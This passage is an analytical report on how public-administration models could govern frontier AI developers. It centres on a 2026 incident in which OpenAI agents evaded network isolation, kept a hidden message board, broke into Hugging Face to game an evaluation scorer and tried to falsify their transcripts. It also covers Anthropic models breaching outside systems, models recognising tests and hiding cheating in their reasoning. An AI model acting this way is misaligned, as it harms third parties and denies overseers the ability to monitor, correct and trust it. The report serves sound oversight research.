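# Public-administration models for governing frontier AI developers

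## The administrative models and what each takes for granted

Public administration is the work of carrying out government decisions, and the academic field that studies how to do it. Since the late nineteenth century, its scholars and practitioners have developed a few broad models. A government that wants to oversee advanced artificial intelligence will use one of these models or a mixture of them, whether or not anyone names it.

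The companies to be overseen are frontier AI developers, which train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Everyone includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most people would add Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the same kind of system. Governments buy some of these companies' products, but most of the money for the work comes from investors, commercial customers and, at Google and Meta, the profits of older businesses.

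A state might try to govern four activities of frontier AI developers. Training turns large amounts of data and computing power into a model. Internal deployment is the company's use of that model for its own work, such as writing code for the next one, before or without a public release. Release lets other people use the model, through an online service or as files to download. Security means protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) from theft and keeping the model within the limits the company has set. Anyone can try out a released model, but the other activities happen on the company's own premises and computers, and outsiders know little about them beyond what the company publishes or the law requires it to hand over.

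### Traditional public administration

The oldest model combines state planning, administrative hierarchy and professional delivery. In state planning, the state uses ownership, contracts, orders or targets to decide what to produce, who produces it and how fast. In an administrative hierarchy, officials apply written rules under superiors who answer to an elected government. Professional delivery leaves the quality of the work mainly to trained people and the standards of their profession.

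Hierarchy has the best-known theory behind it. Woodrow Wilson, later US president, argued in *The Study of Administration* (1887) that politicians should set officials' tasks and then leave their offices alone. For example, a legislature decides that there will be a tax, and officials assess and collect it. Wilson thought officials needed large powers and wide discretion to be held responsible, because the public can watch and blame one named person but can't find the culprit when many people share the power. Voters should criticise policy but leave the daily detail to officials, as a householder trusts the cook with the ovens.

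In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1921/22) described an organisation in which each office has a fixed area of competence, higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials work from written files, train for the job, draw a salary, expect a career and apply general rules that they can learn. On this theory, an agency with the power to regulate a matter should do so by general rule, not by a separate command for each case. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that this is an "ideal type", a purified model with which real cases can be compared. Weber thought bureaucracy was as superior to other forms of organisation as machines are to handwork, above all in speed and precision. But he said the same of bureaucracy in private business and called the largest capitalist enterprises unequalled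 examples of it, so good organisation gives the state no particular advantage over a large company.

Weber was also much more pessimistic than Wilson about political control. He wrote that the political master, whether a king, a parliament or the people, is always a "dilettante" facing the expert. Frederick the Great, for example, issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them. Weber added that officials guard their knowledge and prefer a poorly informed parliament to a well-informed one. He states this as close to a general law based on historical examples, which calls for some caution. He left open whether the power of officials was growing in the states of his day.

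Stephen Osborne (2010), in *The New Public Governance?*, a chapter that expands an article of 2006, gives the modern textbook version. He dates traditional public administration from the late nineteenth century to around 1980 and lists its elements:

- the supremacy of law
- officials who mainly apply fixed rules
- a bureaucracy that helps to shape policy as well as carrying it out
- a split between politics and administration
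- budgets that change in small steps
- the dominance of the professional in delivering services

The list is based on what Osborne calls a unitary state, in which government makes and carries out policy along a single vertical line. Planning, though not listed by name, comes in with the post-war welfare state. Osborne treats this as the model's high point in Britain, when people looked to the state to meet all their social and economic needs.

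Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which opened in 1948, shows the parts working together. The Ministry of Health planned capacity, and its officials recommended between 100 and 150 beds per million people for neurological patients and a neurology service in every regional centre, according to *British Romantic Generalism in the Age of Specialism, 1870–1990*. The Hospital Plan of 1962 was later the basis for a national scheme of district general hospitals, according to the Nuffield Trust's 70-year perspective on the NHS.

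A hierarchy of boards stood between the ministry and the hospital wards. A 1968 government consultation paper, summarised in *Exploring 70 Years of the British National Health Service through Anniversary Documents*, counted 14 regional hospital boards, 330 hospital management committees and 36 boards of governors for teaching hospitals. The teaching hospitals bypassed the regional boards and answered directly to the minister. *National Health Service Management in the 1980s* notes that doctors held many of the seats on these bodies.

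Doctors largely decided what happened to patients. One practitioner who contributed to *The History of Mental Health Services in Modern England* remembered that, within financial limits, "doctors could do what they thought was best", and that anybody with an idea for a new service could start it if it cost little. A doctor's memory of doctors' freedom may be rosy, but it fits the other evidence. The Health Foundation, a British charity, reports a description of early NHS policy-making as "exhortation" and circulars instead of command and control. Ministry officials, whom the press often accused of over-centralising, increasingly left local management to the regional boards. So even where the state owned the hospitals and paid the staff, it got many of its results by trusting the medical profession.

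### Contracts, targets and networks

From the late 1970s, governments in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere began to run public services more like businesses. Christopher Hood's *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (1991) describes these reforms as New Public Management, a term he coined. According to Page and McLean's *Christopher Hood*, the term soon spread well beyond universities. The model governs services by contracts, competition and measured targets. Hood found seven doctrines in it: named managers with the freedom to manage, explicit measures of performance, rewards tied to results, the break-up of large departments into separate units, competition for contracts, private-sector styles of employment, and tight spending. The state specifies an output, somebody supplies it, and the state checks the figures. Hood's main reservation, which bears directly on AI, was that a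 system designed for frugality may, if pushed far enough, do worse on honesty and resilience, the other two kinds of administrative value he identified. An organisation that wants to avoid catastrophe needs spare capacity, freely shared information and staff who can admit mistakes. It also has to control how people work, because controls on measured output alone give them reasons to misreport. Hood offered this as a hypothesis, and complained that there was little independent evidence even on whether the reforms saved money.

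Under New Public Governance, the state works through networks of public and private bodies and negotiated agreements. Osborne assumes that the state cannot do much alone, since many interdependent organisations deliver its services and many separate processes shape its policies. Erik-Hans Klijn, a Dutch scholar of such networks, gives public–private partnerships and interactive decision-making as examples. The participants rely on lasting relationships more than on orders or prices, and they negotiate among themselves who is accountable to whom. Safety commitments that a government and several AI developers worked out together would fit this model. Osborne acknowledges that the partners are rarely equals and often disagree about their aims. He does not recommend the model as the best way to govern, and he warns that all three of his regimes are simplifications that overlap in practice.

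### The principal–agent problem

All of these models face what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and may want something else. The principal may misjudge the agent before hiring it, and afterwards may not know what it is doing. Hood counts the theory of this problem among the intellectual roots of New Public Management, and Weber's dilettante is an older version of the principal. The usual remedies are to pay for results, to inspect, and to keep a competitor in reserve. Weber also describes rulers who surrounded themselves with councils of experts so that the experts would keep one another in check.

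A small calculation shows why inspection matters so much. Suppose a company saves an amount *G* by skipping a safeguard, an overseer catches it with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. A company that cares only about money will keep the safeguard if

*p* × *F* > *G*

If a hypothetical company saves $50 million by breaking a rule and the overseer catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter it. If the overseer catches one in two, the fine only has to exceed $100 million. Heavier penalties can offset poor visibility within limits, since a company cannot pay more than it owns and no fine will undo a very large accident.

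In a democracy the problem repeats along a chain of delegation. Voters hand authority to a legislature, the legislature to a government, and the government to its officials, and each is supposed to account to the one before. Oversight of frontier AI adds the developer as a last link, an unusual one because the agency did not choose the developer, does not pay it and cannot easily replace it. The developer's managers are already agents of the company's owners, so any duty they owe to the public has to come from a law or an agreement.

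### Companies that pay for themselves

The central mismatch is that these models were developed for services the state provides or pays for. That role gave the state most of its power, since an owner can give orders, a purchaser can withhold payment, and a partner can take its contribution elsewhere. These powers have little effect on a privately funded AI developer. No minister can cut its budget or reassign its engineers, and if the government cancels a contract, the company loses one customer. When Osborne describes the state under New Public Management as "regulatory", he means that it regulates the independent units that deliver public services.

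The state's remaining tools are mostly legal. It can forbid, license, tax, inspect and compel disclosure, but it needs to know what is going on to do any of these.

Weber argued a century ago that officials know more than almost anyone they deal with, except private businesses in their own fields. Companies take more care to get the facts right because a miscalculation may put them out of business, while an official who gets a statistic wrong suffers no direct economic loss. Companies' secrets are also safer in their own books than a ministry's are in its files. He concluded that the authorities can influence economic life only within narrow limits, and that their measures often fail to work as intended because the businesses concerned know more than they do.

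This mismatch can be overstated. Wilson wrote while the United States was creating national railroad commissioners, and he was sure that the state must make itself "master of masterful corporations", although he said little about how, except that it would take wisdom and experience. Today bank supervisors examine private companies from the inside. Weber was describing officials who look at a business from outside, and a statute that gives officials access to a company's records changes that premise, although it does not supply people who can understand them. Developers also need things that governments control, such as permission to build data centres. The mismatch is probably smallest for release, since governments have long experience of regulating products on sale, and largest for internal deployment, where there may be no product.

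### Five tests

The assumptions that fail, or might fail, for frontier developers suggest five questions to ask of any proposed arrangement.

1. Does the state have the capability, or can it get it? Capability here means people, computing power and access to the models. Weber could take expertise for granted because his officials trained for a settled body of work. How much the state needs depends on the job. To run a frontier project, it must be able to build such systems; to license one, it must be able to judge somebody else's tests.

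2. Can it see the work? A planner in the NHS could count beds, and a purchaser under New Public Management can count outputs. Much of what matters at a developer leaves no public trace, so the answer depends on what the overseer may demand, and on whether it can check what it receives.

3. Can it act in time? Weber praised the speed of bureaucracy, but he was comparing it with committees and unpaid local notables. The comparison that matters now is with the developers. The clock starts when something changes inside the company and stops when a decision takes effect there, so it includes the time that officials need to notice and to decide.

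4. Does its authority reach the company? Weber's official has a fixed jurisdiction, and Osborne's unitary state makes and executes policy within one government. A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in dozens. A state may have a law on paper that covers the company and still have no practical means to enforce an order against it.

5. Does it answer to elected bodies? Somebody has to be able to trace a decision about a developer back to officials, ministers, legislators and finally voters. Under a hierarchy the route is at least clear on the organisation chart. In a network the participants negotiate it, and a private assessor whom the company pays is not on the route at all unless a law puts it there.

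The answers can differ by activity, so an arrangement that works well for release may be useless for training. They can also conflict. Wide discretion lets an official act quickly and, in Wilson's view, makes the official easier to hold to account, since everyone knows whom to blame. But if Weber is right that politicians are dilettantes compared with expert officials, the legislature still won't be able to tell whether the official's decision was bad.

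## Finding out what an overseer can see inside a developer

The standard account of what superiors can and cannot see comes from James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist (not the president of the same surname). In *Bureaucracy* (1989, reissued in 2000), he asked whether managers can watch what front-line staff do all day, and whether they can see what difference the work makes. The answers give four types of agency:

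- In a production agency, managers can see both. A pensions office can count the claims its clerks process and check that the right money went out. It can manage by targets, though Wilson warned that staff may neglect whatever the targets leave out.
- In a procedural agency, managers can see the work but not its results. A workplace safety inspectorate knows which factories its inspectors visited, but not how many illnesses the visits prevented. Managers fall back on rules about how to do the job.
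- In a craft agency, managers can see the results but not the work. Nobody follows a detective around hour by hour, but the chief finds out whether the detective solved the case. Managers judge by results and leave the methods to training and professional pride.
- In a coping agency, managers can see neither. A head teacher can't sit in on every lesson, and can't separate the school's effect on a child from the family's. That leaves careful recruitment, handling complaints, and not much else.

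Wilson was writing about managers and their own staff. For AI, the developer takes the place of the front-line staff and the overseer that of the manager, which is a weaker position because the overseer doesn't recruit anybody. Without special access, an overseer would face roughly this:

| Activity | Can it see the work? | Can it see the result? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release testing | Yes, if it can repeat the tests | Partly: common faults show up in use, rare and severe ones may not | Procedural |
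| Training runs | No | Partly: testers can measure a model's skills, but bad habits are harder to find | Craft for skills, coping for habits |
| Internal deployment | No | No: there are no customers to complain | Coping |
| Security of model weights | Yes, by inspection and mock attacks | No: a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place | Procedural |
| Incident reporting | No: detection happens inside the company | Sometimes: an outside victim may speak up | Craft with an outside victim, otherwise coping |

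Some of these placements are debatable. Release testing would be production work if a good score meant a safe product, which is nearly true for simple faults. But Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, would call safety in general a nonoperational goal. He suggested looking at how private schools, colleges and hospitals deal with the same difficulty in defining success.

The placements also depend on how much access the overseer has. If a developer shares its logs with the overseer, internal deployment moves from coping to procedural, because the overseer can then check whether staff followed the company's own rules. At present, the developer mostly decides whether to share them.

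### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence on who can see what inside a developer comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator who looked only at released products would have had no reason to examine it.

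OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

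On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. A security team repaired it and in doing so wiped the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Testing resumed, the agents had a new board by 8 July, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face. The investigation did not begin until an alert on 19 July, and the next day it linked the agents to the break-in. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to an OpenAI conference talk, the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

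The Regulatory Review highlights a part of *Bureaucracy* that fits this case well. Operators, managers and executives have different roles and incentives, and some problems arise that none of them deals with. At OpenAI, one team had seen the board, the on-call staff had the alert, and the leaders had the authority to stop everything. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

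This is a problem for any law that requires companies to report incidents they know about, because it is unclear when OpenAI knew. By its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI had known for about eight weeks if the team that saw the board counts as the company, 24 days if the on-call staff do, 16 days if the security team does, and one day if only the investigators who made the link do.

### What outsiders could establish

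OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. Redwood's summary, under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

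These findings look solid because the investigators could check messages against transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning step by step. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

The early drafts were based on much less evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day site visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice, and on the last visit gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. If the investigation had ended on the planned date, METR would have reported on about a fifth of the transcripts it finally had.

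Even so, the investigation had limits. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't question it. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught them making errors, expects that it missed others, and cannot rule out that the agents lied.

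The agreed scope was a bigger limit. It excluded the questions an overseer would want to start with: whether the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's inquiry and repairs were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR says the formal window started on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The sightings in May fell outside both windows, and what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

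In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the case. The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, according to the panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). The panel found that several layers failed at once, including network isolation, monitoring and response, according to extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel warned in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

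OpenAI, METR and the UN panel largely agree, but their accounts are not independent. METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and the panel worked from what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had published.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical one. The objection is partly fair. The panel did name neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it called the way companies train agents the graver concern. The sources it lists are also a poor basis for judging whether somebody should have stopped the run in June, which is a question about people and decisions. The three critics and two colleagues had already complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not shown how it secures its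 own independence.

### How long the news took to get out

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may not know about an incident until it looks for one. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest test to April. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

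OpenAI issued its first public notice (2026) on 21 July. The message board became public at a conference on 5 August, and the account of what staff had seen was public by 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report.

| Developer | Event | Date | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents start a message board | 12 May | 5 August | 85 days |
| OpenAI | A team sees the board and forbidden internet access | Late May | By 26 August | About 3 months |
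| OpenAI | Staff let a run continue after an alert | 27 June | By 26 August | About 2 months |
| OpenAI | Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI | The same break-in, with OpenAI named as the source | 11 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 days |
| Anthropic | Earliest of the first three incidents | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

The victim disclosed with the shortest delay. The events that stayed inside OpenAI took two or three months to come out, and might never have come out if Hugging Face had not been affected. The table probably understates the problem, since it can only include incidents that somebody found and disclosed.

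### Why measured targets fail here

Setting a target and checking the figures, as New Public Management recommends, can mislead an overseer who can't watch the work. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the targets that the NHS in England imposed in the early 2000s, when a hospital's chief executive could lose their job over a bad rating. Reported waiting times fell dramatically, and some of the improvement was surely real. But ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. Some hospitals, required to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, kept them waiting outside in ambulances so that the clock would not start. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target,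 and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood pointed out that using targets means assuming that the part being measured represents the whole and that the people being measured can't game it. Both assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI. A test can only sample what a model might do, and a developer has the usual reasons to pick a flattering sample. With AI, the model itself may also game the test by behaving differently when it is being tested.

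Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline.

Some agents in OpenAI's July tests went further. According to OpenAI, they read public material about the evaluation and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer as well as whether it was right. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face to make the cheating look legitimate. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check.

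The target was part of the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that some tasks were impossible as set. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An NHS manager with a four-hour limit and no free beds was in a similar position. An overseer that sets a safety score no model can honestly reach should expect cheating.

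Test results also depend heavily on the setting. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. So an overseer who tests the public product may learn very little about how the same model behaves in the laboratory.

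Many people hope to avoid these difficulties by reading the model's reasoning. Today's leading models write out intermediate steps before they act, and METR's whole investigation relied on these traces. It is uncertain how long they will stay useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model with penalties for reasoning that revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

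In the July incident, agents worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts it had. These entries were small trials and easy to spot. Greenblatt notes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. When OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the transcripts, it flagged many of the dangerous actions, which suggests that reading the transcripts at the time would have helped a good deal.

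Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". She may well be right, but this is an advocate's judgement, not a measurement. The evidence that models recognise when they are being tested is stronger than the evidence that their reasoning has become unreadable.

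OpenAI's remedy for its own monitoring is procedural in Wilson's sense. Monitors are to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and work will stop automatically if nobody resolves it. An outsider with the right access could check that this happens, but could not tell from the alerts alone whether the monitors catch the problems that matter.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is to a model's outputs. An outsider who can give a model questions and tasks needs only one example to confirm that it has a certain skill or misbehaves in a certain way. Finding no example is much weaker evidence that the skill or misbehaviour is absent, because the model may recognise the test, the tester may not have tried hard enough, or the company may run the model differently in-house. Public access also covers only released models, and the model mainly responsible in this case had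 not been released.

Logs, which include transcripts and network records, show what models did. With them METR could count the agents and follow the attack from day to day. But it matters a great deal who selects the logs and how many the overseer can search. If *k* of a company's *N* transcripts contain a serious incident and an overseer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

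1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

Suppose that each of Anthropic's four incidents appeared in only one of the 141,000 transcripts. An overseer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding at least one of them, and would have needed to read around 22,000 for an even chance. Inspectors ordinarily rely on spot checks, but these are nearly useless for finding rare events. The overseer has to search every transcript, which requires using AI and accepting the kinds of errors that METR found in its own AI analysts.

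Overseers can use staff interviews and documents to confirm what the company knew, when it knew it, and who decided what. They can't learn from logs why on-call staff let the June run continue. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the agents' behaviour and the data, but management decisions were out of scope. Public officials can demand this material. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more detail, according to CyberScoop, and Alabama's then issued a subpoena. These requests came after OpenAI had disclosed the incident, and subpoenas are a poor way to discover incidents that aren't already known, though they are useful for following up.

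At the deepest level, an outsider can examine the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, and the data and rewards that shaped it. They could then test how a behavior arose. OpenAI says that complex cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Outsiders cannot confirm this from a list of the agents' actions. Examining the model's internals might also show whether its written reasoning matches what it is computing, but the methods for doing this are new, and overseers should not count on a clear answer.

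These levels don't replace one another. An engineer with the weights still can't tell who ignored an alert, and reading every email won't tell a lawyer what the model will do next. None of them includes the power to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's.

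### Why developers limit access, and the replies

Developers' most common reason for withholding information is commercial secrecy. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version and removed some figures. On the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter wondered whether OpenAI mostly wanted to protect research secrets around the main model. Commercial secrecy seems like a reason to limit what an overseer publishes, not what it sees. Bank examiners, for example, routinely read confidential files. OpenAI's removals seem to have done little harm within the agreed scope, since METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

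Security is a better reason to limit access. Each additional person with access to a dangerous model is another way for it to leak, and OpenAI had restricted access to its model because of what the model had done. An overseer can remove much but not all of this risk by working on the company's premises and machines, as METR did. An inquiry also takes up time. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct exact times for the agents' individual actions with the time and computing power available, and its staff were answering outsiders' questions while still investigating the incident themselves. These complaints are fair when an inquiry has to be set up during an emergency, but they have less force when the company has arranged access in advance.

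A more radical objection is that access would not help much. *Governing Hyperobjects*, an article in the Network Law Review, presents AI as too large and spread out for regulators' institutions to see at all, like the climate or the internet. This may be true of AI as a whole, but the article concedes that people can locate and regulate any particular system in use, and a developer's training run is a particular system. The agents at OpenAI left 1.2 million entries on a message board that nobody with the authority to stop them had read.

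The hardest objection for an overseer concerns candour. OpenAI did not have to invite METR, and a harsh enough report might have led other developers not to invite anybody. METR admits that it was aware of this and that it affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is worrying because an assessor who depends on the next invitation has a reason to be gentle. Compulsory access would remove that reason, but companies under compulsion may write less down and let lawyers answer the questions. It is hard to say from one incident which problem is worse, but in this one voluntary access did not extend to whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

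## Comparing the speed of development with the speed of oversight

An overseer with excellent access can still act too late. To judge whether an oversight arrangement is fast enough, its designer needs to know how quickly the models change and how long the overseer takes to notice, decide and act.

### How fast the models are changing

The most quoted measure comes from METR, which gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, and there are many two-hour tasks it can't do at all.

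How quickly the time horizon doubles depends on the start date used. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of four months, which is close to METR's estimate since 2023.

None of these numbers is very reliable. The figure for the period since 2023 was 165 days before METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) added that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and METR (2026) found them 40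 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

A bigger problem is that the models are becoming too capable for the test to measure. The January revision more than doubled the number of long tasks, but by 8 May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An agency that wrote a 20-hour threshold into a rule in January would have had no reliable way to apply it by May. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

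Developers publish their own figures on how much research AI does for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

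METR, an outside organisation, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Staff claimed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

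METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

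### Counting doublings

If an official process takes *t* days and capability doubles every *d* days, the number of doublings that pass in the meantime is

*t* / *d*

and capability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*).

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, about 1,930 days later. At METR's long-run rate, the length of task a model can do would double nearly ten times in that period, to about 900 times its starting value.

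| Process | Days | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at 120 days | Doublings at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One METR time-horizon evaluation | 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | 78 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A task force with 120 days to report | 120 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| AI Act, from passage to enforcement powers | about 800 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | about 1,930 | 9.8 | – | – |

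(The last row uses only the long-run rate because the faster ones describe later models.)

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) dates the Act's final passage to May 2024, so about four of the ten doublings came after that. A government that wants to move faster might first try to shorten the period after passage, although agencies need some of that time to hire people and companies need some of it to comply. A 120-day task force is far quicker, but it only produces advice, and one doubling may pass before anybody acts on it.

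These figures do not measure how obsolete a law is. The length of task a model can do is not the same as danger, and some legal duties hardly age. A requirement to report break-ins makes as much sense after ten doublings as before, though a list of approved tests or a numerical threshold may be out of date after two.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for every new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review of the model. A separate independent body sets the scope of the review beforehand. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They chose "check" over "understand" because reviewers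 can finish a review even though they might never finish understanding the model.

Their main concern is what they call review debt, which a developer accumulates when it trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, and its only review team needs three months for each. After a year, the company has built six models and the team has reviewed four. Hiring a second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the next model was finished.

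Something similar may already be happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. If so, it finished about two of them during METR's one assessment. The comparison is loose because METR was studying the company's pace, not reviewing each model.

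AI might speed up oversight as well as development, but the early evidence is discouraging. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can mark automatically, which does not include deciding what to test for.

The ratio of the two durations can serve as a warning, but it would be a poor measure of safety, because a long review can miss the main danger and a short one can be excellent. A company could get a good ratio by allowing its reviewers only one week. It could also start timing development late, or declare a review complete when the reviewers still didn't understand the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to time both periods and keep the raw logs. They also want each developer to publish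 in advance what reviewers must complete before the next step can begin. Unlike the ratio, this rule can stop a developer from proceeding. The proposal is reasonable but, as they admit, unproven, and three of them work on tools for this kind of review.

### Ways to act faster

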